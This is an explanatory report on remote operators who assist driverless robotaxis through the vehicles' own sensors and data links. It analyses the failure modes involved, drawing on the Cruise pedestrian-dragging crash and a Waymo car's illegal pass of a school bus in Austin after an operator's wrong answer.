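# Remote robotaxi operators who see only through the vehicle's own sensors and data link

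## What remote operators do and how the road reaches their screen

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car. When the ADS cannot resolve a situation, the car can stop, send a question over the mobile network to a remote operator in a control room, and wait for a reply. The operator sees the road only through the car's own cameras and other sensors, and the pictures travel over the same connection as the replies. One fault can therefore take away both the ADS's ability to handle a situation and the human help meant to back it up.

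On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo (2026), the leading American robotaxi company, later explained to the California Public Utilities Commission how its cars responded. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the ADS also sends a remote operator a request to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. Operators usually reply promptly. From about five that afternoon, however, requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars with working sensors and a working ADS stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion.

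### Who is driving

Most of the industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. It calls driving the "dynamic driving task", which covers watching the road and responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, steering, controlling speed and signalling. Robotaxis are Level 4 on its scale of 0 to 5, which means the automated driving system (ADS) does the whole task within set limits and brings the vehicle to safety without human help when something goes wrong.

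In J3016, remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS keeps driving throughout. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of the driving task in real time by steering, braking or accelerating. SAE does not count remote driving as automated driving, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). The distinction matters most when the connection is slow. During a half-second delay, an ADS waiting for advice keeps steering and braking, while a remotely driven car keeps following an old command.

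Some tasks are hard to classify as either assistance or driving. An operator who draws a path around a parked lorry has decided where the car will go, yet still counts as an assistant, because the ADS does the steering and may refuse the path. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, adopted this reading in a best practice that defines assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control (AVSC, 2023). Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told him that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, led the push for these definitions. Aurora now declares that it conforms to them, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if an outside body had written them. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the industry's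 wording and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers.

BSI, the British standards body, followed SAE's definition of remote driving in 2022. BSI (2023) broadened the definition to include a person who monitors the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under the 2023 definition, someone who watches a car with a finger on a stop button is a remote driver, even if they never steer. Its definition of remote assistance excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

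### One help request from start to finish

Requests for remote help start in the car. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company's automated driving system sends a request when a scene is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. Motional, which runs its remote centre from Las Vegas, described a car that comes to a safe stop, then sends its question with a proposed plan. When a May Mobility vehicle needs to go outside its pre-approved behaviour, it proposes a manoeuvre, and an operator approves it or suggests another. All of these arrangements depend on the software flagging a problem, so operators are not alerted when it confidently misreads a scene.

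Driving software passes numbers between its modules, so the question then has to be translated into text that a person can read. Aurora's *Teleassist* (2019), an early account of the company's plans, describes a layer that attaches plain text to those numbers ("Should I go around this vehicle?") and converts the person's reply back into a form that the planning software can use. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, a technician gets a short message in a small coloured window at the side of the screen, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*.

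Waymo then matches the request with a free operator who is certified for that type of question. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests but cannot connect to a car at will, because company software assigns them to cases. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), its operators see live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional graphic of what the car perceives, and they can rewind to the moments before the request. Zoox told Markey that its staff can also hear what the ADS picks up and see what it intends to do.

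The operator can reply with a plain yes, tell the car which lane a row of cones is closing, ask it to use a particular lane, or propose a path. A Zoox technician draws the new route on the screen with a mouse.

Before the car acts, the ADS checks the reply against what its sensors show at that moment. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make room and rejoined the road as the operator had proposed. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice in this way. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* contrasts those assurances with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on an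 operator's wrong information. Sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, but they are much less useful for catching an operator's wrong answer to the question that the ADS could not settle itself.

Waymo says operators answer requests within seconds on average, then return to a general pool. It also says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an operator answers. This may well show that the cars need little help, although a request can also be resolved because an obstacle, such as a lorry, moves away. If a problem cannot be solved remotely, Waymo and Motional can send staff to the vehicle.

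### The chain from sensor to screen

The exchange runs through a chain of equipment, and the vehicle needs only part of that chain to drive alone.

| Link in the chain | What it does | Needed to drive alone? | Needed for remote help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | Record the scene | Yes | Yes |
| Perception software | Picks out vehicles, people, lanes and signals | Yes | For the 3D graphic, not for plain video |
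| Video compression | Shrinks the pictures to fit the connection | No | Yes |
| Modem and antennas | Send and receive data | No | Yes |
| Mobile network and internet | Carry data between car and company | No | Yes |
| Company servers | Route the request to an operator | No | Yes |
| Workstation and display | Show the scene and take the reply | No | Yes |
| Return path | Carries the reply back through the same equipment | No | Yes |
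| Planning and control software | Tests the reply, chooses a path, steers and brakes | Yes | Yes |

Engineers usually treat the modem, network, servers and workstation as one thing, the link. The operator needs every part of it, and the sensors as well. Mud on a camera lens spoils the picture for both the ADS and the operator, unless another sensor covers the same patch of road. If the network fails, the ADS can still drive, but the operator receives nothing.

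The perception software is the only thing the vehicle depends on that a remote operator can bypass. If the software mistakes a floating plastic bag for a solid object, an operator watching the plain video can still recognise the bag. The 3D graphic does not help the operator catch such errors, because it shows the scene as the software has interpreted it. Compression removes detail from the video, and the picture is a fraction of a second old when it appears.

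The "No" entries in the third column need a qualification. A vehicle that is physically able to drive without the link may still stay stopped without it if its designers programmed it to wait for an answer. This happened to the cars at San Francisco's dark traffic lights.

### Stopping, and failing together

If a circuit fails while someone is walking down a cellar staircase at night, both lamps on it go out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause removes two or more protections. A torch with its own battery still works, so it is an independent backup, a protection that survives the fault it is there to cover. Without a torch, the person can sit down on the step and wait. Somebody might trip over them, but the position is stable. It corresponds to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should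 not continue its trip.

A remote operator sees the road only through the vehicle's own sensors and data link. When the sensors have a usable view, the operator may be able to identify an object that the driving software can't. When the sensors lose that view, the operator loses it too.

In an invented example, two protections each fail on one occasion in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in 10,000. If one in ten of each protection's failures comes from a cause that strikes both, they fail together about once in 925 occasions, roughly eleven times as often. More than nine-tenths of those double failures come from the shared cause, so improving either protection in other respects hardly changes the total. A safety argument that multiplies the ADS's failure rate by the operator's failure rate treats the two as independent, so it underestimates double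 failures if they share a camera.

The ADS normally brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and it needs working sensors and steering to do so. Zoox told Markey that its vehicles can pull over without a connection to the control room, and most of the other companies made similar claims. J3016 uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop when a failure disables the ADS itself. Either kind of stop can be dangerous in some places. For example, other drivers may run into a car that has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway.

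A remote person could add three things. The first is judgement, a better interpretation of the same pictures, which the dark traffic light and the row of cones call for. The test of judgement is how often operators answer correctly when the ADS could not. The second is a view of the scene from something other than the vehicle's sensors. An operator who has only the car's own feed gets very little of this, but a company can supply it by other means. Since the San Francisco power cut, Waymo has had a system that marks a whole region as blacked out, which gives each car information its own cameras could not provide. The third is availability when the vehicle fails. The operator must be reachable, and able to do something useful, when the sensors, the computer or the modem has stopped working. Success on judgement is no evidence of success on availability, because the questions that test judgement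 come from vehicles whose sensors and modems work.

### How the companies use their remote staff

The replies Markey received in February and March 2026 allow a comparison of seven companies, based on the companies' own descriptions. None disclosed how often its remote staff step in. Only Waymo cited an outside audit. The certification company TÜV SÜD conducted it in 2025 and checked, among other things, whether the work really was remote assistance.

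| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? | Vehicle's behaviour if help or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, indicate a lane, propose a path | No, apart from a tool that can prompt a crawl off a fast road | Drives on to a suitable place and pulls over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | Can pull over unaided |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, direct it to move or stop | No | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
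| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres outside pre-approved behaviour | No | Withheld as confidential |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | Comes to a safe state |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice on request | No | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, reboot systems | Yes, at low speed and as a last resort | Not disclosed |

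Six of the seven say they provide only remote assistance, but they differ in whether anyone watches the vehicles between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says its operators respond to specific requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Zoox's remote team does monitor the fleet, but its members give guidance only when the ADS asks for it and have no duty to prevent collisions in real time. The British definition depends on the purpose of the monitoring, so Zoox's staff count as remote assistants because they have no such duty.

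The companies also disagree about what the help is for. Motional wrote that its remote staff serve "in a support capacity" and not as a failsafe, whereas Waymo called its requests for help "a helpful safety redundancy". Motional also reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, after it had improved the cars' lane changes and other avoiding manoeuvres, the share was about 6%. The questions that reach operators therefore change as the software improves, and evidence about how well people answered the old questions may not apply to the new ones.

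Waymo reported service in six American cities in February and had reached 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November the company took its cars off interstates nationwide, after California had banned them from the state's freeways, and issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control. One of its cars had tried to drive past a police patrol that was slowing all the lanes of a freeway. Closed lanes are the standard example of a question for a remote operator, and Waymo used one in 2024 to explain its service. Leaving the freeways also removes most of the need for Waymo's crawling tool, which moves a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey.

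Tesla now relies more on its remote staff. According to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), the company has removed the safety monitors who used to ride in its robotaxis from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and in September it opened public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. When a Cybercab gets stuck, a police officer or Tesla field worker cannot get in and steer it away.

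The record of Tesla's remote operators is short and hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, counted five collisions under remote control in Tesla's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes them. In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barrier. Both crashes came before Tesla's letter of 26 March, in which the company did not answer Markey's question about crashes. In May a car hit a tree stump in Houston. In August one operator touched a parked SUV in Dallas while trying to free a car that had stopped beside a concrete mixer, and another hit a dumpster in an Austin alley, both at about walking pace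 or less.

Lambert also pointed out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is because the data consist of crash reports. The five cases show that Tesla uses remote driving and that crashes have happened during it, but they don't show how often takeovers end in a crash, because Tesla does not disclose how many ended without one.

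## Checking what the operator can see that the vehicle cannot

A remote operator can correct the ADS only when the information the ADS missed appears on a screen and someone looks at it. Perception faults therefore fall into three kinds. In the first, the sensors never capture the object. In the second, they capture it, but the software cannot classify it with confidence. In the third, they capture it, but the software misidentifies it and sends no help request.

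### Three ways to miss an object

Sensors fail to capture an object when a parked van hides it, when mud covers a lens, or when glare or darkness makes the picture unusable. The car's own body also hides the road beside it. Suppose a roof sensor is 2 metres above the road and 0.6 metres in from the edge of the roof, and the edge is 1.5 metres high. The lowest line of sight that clears the edge drops half a metre over those 0.6 metres, so it meets the road 1.8 metres from the car. The sensor cannot see anything flat on the ground closer than that, and a person lying down, with a body 30 centimetres high, is completely hidden within about 1.4 metres. Lower cameras and short-range sensors can cover this strip, but they usually face outwards, so the space underneath the car stays hidden.

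An operator watching the live feed cannot see anything that is hidden from the vehicle's sensors. However, an operator who can rewind the footage, as Waymo's can, may find an object that the sensors recorded earlier and then lost. For example, they may see a child walk behind a van and infer that the child is still there.

An operator has the best chance of helping when the sensors captured the object but the software has low confidence about what it is. The ADS then sends the operator a question with the picture, so a person can check. Most people would recognise a set of traffic lights strapped to the back of a lorry at a glance, even if they had never seen this before, because they know what lorries are for. The operator can still answer wrongly, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

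When the software is confidently wrong, nothing prompts anyone to look. The pictures may show the mistake plainly, but they stay in the car.

If operators are consulted only when the software flags uncertainty, they can correct only the errors it flags. Suppose the software makes 100 perception errors that matter and flags 60 of them as uncertain. Operators who answer nine in ten correctly fix 54 and leave 46. Perfect operators would still leave 40. Better training and screens can't reduce the number below 40. The only ways to do that are to make the software flag uncertainty more often, have someone watch without waiting for a request, or add a separate alarm.

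### What the screen removes and adds

Situation awareness means noticing what is in a changing scene, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. A driver builds it up over the whole trip, while a remote operator usually has to build it within seconds, after something has already gone wrong.

Mutzenich and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how people make sense of a driving scene from video. Ten participants watched eight clips of driving on four types of road. When each clip stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what might happen next. Their descriptions mixed understanding and prediction, which older models treat as successive steps. Free descriptions avoid a weakness of fixed questions, which can draw people's attention to things they had not noticed. But we can't tell from ten people describing video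 clips how often a working operator would miss a hazard, or how much a better display would help.

Tener and Lanir (2022), in *Driving from a Distance*, asked people who work with remotely operated vehicles what makes the job hard. Their answers included poor video, restricted visibility, the absence of sound and the loss of physical sensation. This is a good list of what to test, although it doesn't show how much each loss matters.

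Some of the visual detail the operator loses can be calculated. A camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, with evenly spaced pixels, records about 21 pixels per degree, while a person with good eyesight can resolve roughly 60. A pedestrian half a metre wide at a distance of 50 metres takes up a little over half a degree, or about 12 pixels. If the operator's screen is also 1,920 pixels wide and shows nine cameras in a three-by-three grid, each view is only 640 pixels wide and the pedestrian shrinks to about four pixels. The operator can enlarge one view but has to choose it while the pedestrian is still that small.

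Video compression removes more detail before the picture reaches the operator. Encoders send an occasional complete picture and, in between, mostly the changes from one picture to the next. When the connection is poor, they discard faint detail first, and a person in dark clothes on a dark road may appear only as faint detail. The ADS works from the pictures before this loss, so it may have better evidence than the operator about small, distant or dim objects.

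Flat video also lacks depth. Drivers judge distance partly by using two eyes and moving their heads, and many robotaxis measure it with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. An operator looking at a single camera view has to estimate distance from size and context, which is especially difficult close to the bumper. This may have contributed to the low-speed collisions involving Tesla's remote drivers, though there are other possible causes.

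A person in the driver's seat feels and hears a bump, but a remote operator can't feel it and hears it only if the car transmits sound. The car may record the bump in other ways, such as a jolt in its motion sensors or a wheel that spins faster than the others, but the operator can't use these signals unless the screen displays them.

The software also adds boxes, outlines and warnings to the picture on the operator's screen. These help an operator find the right part of the picture quickly, but they also draw attention away from anything the software hasn't marked. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias, and here the suggestions come from the same software whose judgement is in question.

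### The crash at Fifth and Market

On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published annex has large redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two timelines and recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

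At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The ADS had identified her as a pedestrian and tracked her for more than half a minute. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but according to Exponent, it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

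The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. A remote operator had no realistic chance of preventing this. According to Koopman, the car had no continuous remote supervisor, so a person would first have had to connect to it.

The causes of the pullover that came next are better documented. In the last two seconds before impact, the software repeatedly lost and recovered its classification of the woman, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The car braked because it detected something in the space ahead. When the bumper struck her, the collision system used its latest record of nearby objects to locate the impact. By then the lidar could detect little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

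Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to look for a stopping place at the edge of the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the automated driving system treated the position as unacceptable. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

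The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A wide-angle camera on its left side recorded her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The ADS briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The lidar had largely failed to capture her, and the software made a confident mistake about a scene that the camera was recording.

Exponent concluded that the intermittent pedestrian label did not contribute to the pullover, because after a collision the software responded to any object other than a vehicle as if it were a vulnerable person. The software erred because it had her position wrong. This matters for designing operators' screens, because a display with the right label in the wrong place could have reassured an operator as much as one with no label.

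The pullover ended because the woman's body held back one of the wheels. The difference in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after impact, and it stopped at 8.8 seconds. According to the blogger Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems mistook the difference for a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that mistake, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. The Autopian reported that the woman survived.

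### What the remote staff received

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. The timeline below combines the two investigations with Luu's notes. Times run from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | The car | What remote staff had |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits her and records a side collision | Nothing |
| 1.78 s | Stops | No known connection |
| 1.83 s | Starts to pull over | No known connection |
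| By about 5 s | Still moving | A three-second clip, then live video and sound |
| 5.8 s | Wheel-speed mismatch triggers a stop | Live video and sound |
| 8.8 s | Comes to rest | Live video and sound |
| About 3 min | Stationary | A 14-second clip without sound that omits the pullover |
| About 8 min | Stationary | Emergency responders, speaking through the car, ask staff to keep it still |
| About 4 h 45 min | At a Cruise depot | The full 45-second video exists, but nobody at Cruise receives an alert until four hours later |

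The three-second clip was a poor basis for an urgent decision. It was low-resolution and showed four camera views, though it included sound. Fortune (2024) reported that the car had begun to pull over before the clip arrived. If the clip covered the three seconds after the collision, as Luu's notes describe, it would have finished playing at least six seconds after impact, by which time the car had already triggered its own stop.

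Cruise gave conflicting accounts of when its remote staff connected to the car. Its chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote to colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before remote staff connected. On 16 October Cruise answered "yes" when regulators asked whether remote assistance was connected while the car moved forward. Koopman concludes that staff connected partway through the manoeuvre. This fits best with a remote worker's recollection that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

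That recollection comes from notes that a Cruise employee took on 10 and 12 October, when the company interviewed its remote staff. Another worker reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the investigators never tested either account.

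The notes show that one worker knew the car had hit a pedestrian and that another knew it was moving, but not that either of them understood, while it was moving, that she was underneath. The bumps could have come from the wheel running over her or from the dragging, and the notes don't establish which. Koopman writes that the remote team seems to have known about the dragging essentially immediately, which is a stronger claim than the notes support.

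Exponent gives a typical reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for drivers who meet an unexpected hazard at night. An operator who connected five seconds after impact and reacted in two would have ordered a stop at seven seconds, more than a second after the car began stopping on its own. To act before the car did, the operator would have needed live video within about 3.8 seconds of impact, even with no network delay. These reaction times describe drivers who are already watching the road, and a remote worker who has just opened a video feed would probably be slower.

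It is also unclear how quickly the staff could have stopped the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later asked for video up to when police told the remote assistant to disable the automated driving. This suggests that staff could switch it off, but not that they could do so in a second or two, or that they were trained for a car already moving after a crash. Cruise told regulators that remote staff gave their first input after the car had stopped, when they confirmed the collision and spoke to emergency responders.

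The video showed more than the staff reported. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, examined data from the remote assistance centre and told colleagues that the car had stopped beside the Nissan, then driven forward another one or two car lengths. When someone asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, he said he believed so, and that the video showed the car moving up and down. An expert could therefore work this out from the remote centre's data, but Wood was reviewing a recording after the crash and could replay it.

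People under much less pressure missed the dragging even in the best recording. The full video had nine camera views, and one on the left showed the woman under the car. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice-president, showed it to an adviser from the mayor's office the following day. She later said she noticed the car move again but not the dragging. Connection problems interrupted the screening, so it isn't a clean test of the display, but it is a reason not to assume that an operator has seen something because it appears in one of nine small pictures. The full video also had no sound, so it lacked one of the clues the remote worker remembered.

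Information from the remote staff then failed to reach the rest of the company. Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as minor, based on the remote centre's description. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise spoke to the remote workers who had handled the car before its internal review, more than a week after the crash. The remote centre did not call an ambulance, as far as Koopman could establish; a bystander made the emergency call.

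The remote team's early description of a "minor collision" also confused Cruise's own explanation. Before its first meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise prepared an answer that linked the pullover to that description. The description could not have caused the pullover, because the car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping, before anyone in Arizona could have described the collision.

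The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked Cruise in advance whether the automated driving system (ADS) or the remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's account to a state regulator the day after the crash made the question seem unnecessary. In a declaration published by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023), a staff member recalled Cruise saying that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. He said Cruise did not mention that the car had moved a further 20 feet. By Cruise's account the remote backup had worked as designed, but the car had actually moved before asking for help.

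The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's record describes a defect that could make a car pull over after a collision instead of staying still, including when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Staying still was also the change most likely to have made the remote staff useful, because it would have given them time to enlarge the left-hand view, listen, and speak to people on the street. Koopman argues that the car should have needed an operator's approval before it moved, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably struck and had then vanished from its records.

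Waiting delays traffic, and critics had attacked Cruise for months over cars that stopped and blocked the road. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design. But a brief wait after a collision with an unidentified object causes far less delay than the strandings that drew the complaints.

### Better views, and what they still share with the car

The simplest improvement to an operator's screen is to show the unprocessed video beside the labelled version. In the Cruise crash, the left wide-angle camera showed the woman's legs but the software had no record of them, so a view built from the software's tracks could not have shown them. The unprocessed video still depends on the same cameras, onboard computer, modem and mobile network as the rest of the screen. It lets an operator judge the same evidence separately from the software, but only if someone opens it.

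If the software chooses which camera view to enlarge and is wrong about where something happened, the operator may not see that place. After a collision, a safer design would show every close-range view at full resolution, along with sound and the wheel and motion readings, regardless of what the software identified as the object struck. The Cruise car's wheel readings were the only signal that interrupted the dragging. Wheel sensors don't depend on light or a clear lens, and a warning such as "wheel slipping after impact" could have prompted a remote worker to look underneath.

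Extra cameras can let an operator identify objects that the vehicle's other sensors miss. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers discussed a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond the area closest to the car, and whether to ground the fleet until it was ready. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and West decided that the evidence did not justify a shutdown. Better software would have helped the car recognize the legs that its camera had already recorded, but seeing directly underneath a car requires a sensor there.

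A camera under the car has its own lens and angle, so it can keep working through some faults that blind the other cameras. Low cameras collect more dirt and water, and they need lighting at night. The camera shares the car's power supply and usually its computer and modem, so it is no help if one of those fails. It also gives the operator another picture to check.

Views from outside the car remove more of the causes that could make the operator and the car miss the same thing. After the San Francisco crash, bystanders posted video of the scene online. A Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could compare its landmarks with the car's earlier footage and work out that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and found blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the car's final position. Neither the bystanders' video nor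 the contractor's evidence depended on the car's sensors, but both came too late to affect the pullover.

A roadside camera could supply an outside view sooner, and it can keep working when the car's computer has failed or its lenses are dirty. It would probably not show the space under the car, it covers only certain junctions, and the operator needs a quick way to find the right camera. Darkness, fog and heavy rain can degrade both views, and both depend on the operator's workstation and the company's servers. If the camera sends its pictures over the same mobile network as the car, one outage can remove both views. A power cut like the one in San Francisco in December 2025 could disable roadside cameras at the junctions where cars need help with dark traffic lights, unless the cameras have batteries.

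Other robotaxis can serve as outside cameras. A second car across the street may see a child whom a parked van hides from the first, and an operator can compare the two views. But cars from one fleet often carry the same sensors, run the same software and use the same map. If the second car sends only its list of detected objects, it may repeat the first car's mistake, so the operator needs its video as well. A mislabelled lane edge like the one that contributed to the Cruise pullover would be wrong for every car using that map.

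## Checking the vehicle's questions and the operator's answers

A clear view of the road helps only if the operator answers the vehicle's question correctly. In the best-documented failure so far, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote operator gave a wrong answer.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the federal investigators' preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The road has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them, and Texas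 law required drivers to stop and wait.

An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. Once the Waymo car had stopped, its ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed on the Waymo car's right, an operator in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

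Nobody has publicly established what images the operator saw or how old they were. The NTSB has not described the operator's screen, published the times of the question and the reply, or explained why the operator answered "No". Waymo says its operators normally have live video and can rewind it, but that doesn't show that this operator had a working feed or looked at the right part of it.

The operator may have answered "No" because the first three cars, which drove between the bus and the Waymo car, briefly hid the stop arms. A still picture could also have caught the flashing lamps while they were dark, or the operator may have misread the question. Waymo told the television station KXAN that it was testing buses with the school district to understand their lighting patterns better, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing*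 (2026). This suggests that Waymo had difficulty with the lights, but it doesn't explain why the human operator answered "No".

That headline also goes further than the investigators did, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB said only that the robotaxi sent it after stopping. If the passing cars did prompt the question, they made the software less certain about the bus by breaking the law, and the same traffic could have misled an operator who saw it.

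In September 2026 the NTSB's page still carried the preliminary account from March. The agency does not appear to have published a docket, an interview with the operator or a final report since. The investigation began in January and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so it could end in early 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected it to take 12 to 24 months.

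### The recall before the wrong answer

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for months, for a reason that didn't involve an operator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and set off while the bus's signals were still on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

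The car on East Oltorf Street should therefore have had the new software, which stops the ADS from putting the priority-vehicle rule ahead of staying stopped for a bus. The car stopped, sent a question, and moved after receiving the answer "No." Fixing the software's own decisions doesn't protect against a wrong answer from a remote operator.

The repair may also have been incomplete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. By then, the NTSB had added a 25 March incident in Austin to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Neither agency has said how many of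 the later cases involved a remote operator, so we can't tell whether the wrong answer on 12 January was a rare mistake or one of several.

### Why the ADS could not reject the "No"

In their replies to Senator Markey, the companies described the ADS as a check on bad advice. Zoox promised that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the operator's pictures were out of date. Waymo wrote that its ADS "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate".

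These assurances are credible when the operator suggests a path, because the ADS can check the path against its own measurements, as the Waymo car that waited for a cyclist did. An answer about what something means is harder to check. The ADS asked about the bus because its own evidence did not settle the question, so it had no better evidence for testing the reply. An ADS can recognize that guidance "conflicts with reality" only when the guidance conflicts with what its software has detected. If the software cannot determine whether the bus's signals are on, neither "Yes" nor "No" clearly conflicts with what it has detected.

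The ADS still provides some protection after an operator gives a wrong answer. Waymo wrote in its recall report that the sensors used to detect and avoid people kept working while its cars drove past buses. A car that passes a bus illegally can therefore brake for a child it detects. But the law requires drivers to wait partly to protect children they cannot yet see, such as one about to walk out from in front of the bus. Reuters reports that the Austin school district documented a Waymo car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

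The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances. It asked whether the operator held an American driving licence, whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice. The licence question probably matters less here than it would for Waymo's overseas staff, since this operator worked in Michigan, though the NTSB has not said what licence the operator held. Ordinary network delay is an unlikely cause, though the operator could still have seen a much older picture. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American operators, and several cars passed the bus while the Waymo car waited.

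Markey's question about why the car followed the advice is a question about its design. An ADS can treat the operator's answer as evidence and combine it with its own estimate, rather than accept the answer outright. Suppose 1,000 cars stop for buses, and the software correctly puts the chance that the signals are on at 70%. The signals are then on at 700 stops and off at 300. Operators who are right 95% of the time will wrongly answer "No" at 35 of the 700 and correctly answer "No" at 285 of the 300, so about 11% of their "No" answers are wrong. If the software correctly puts the chance at 95% instead, half of the "No" answers are wrong.

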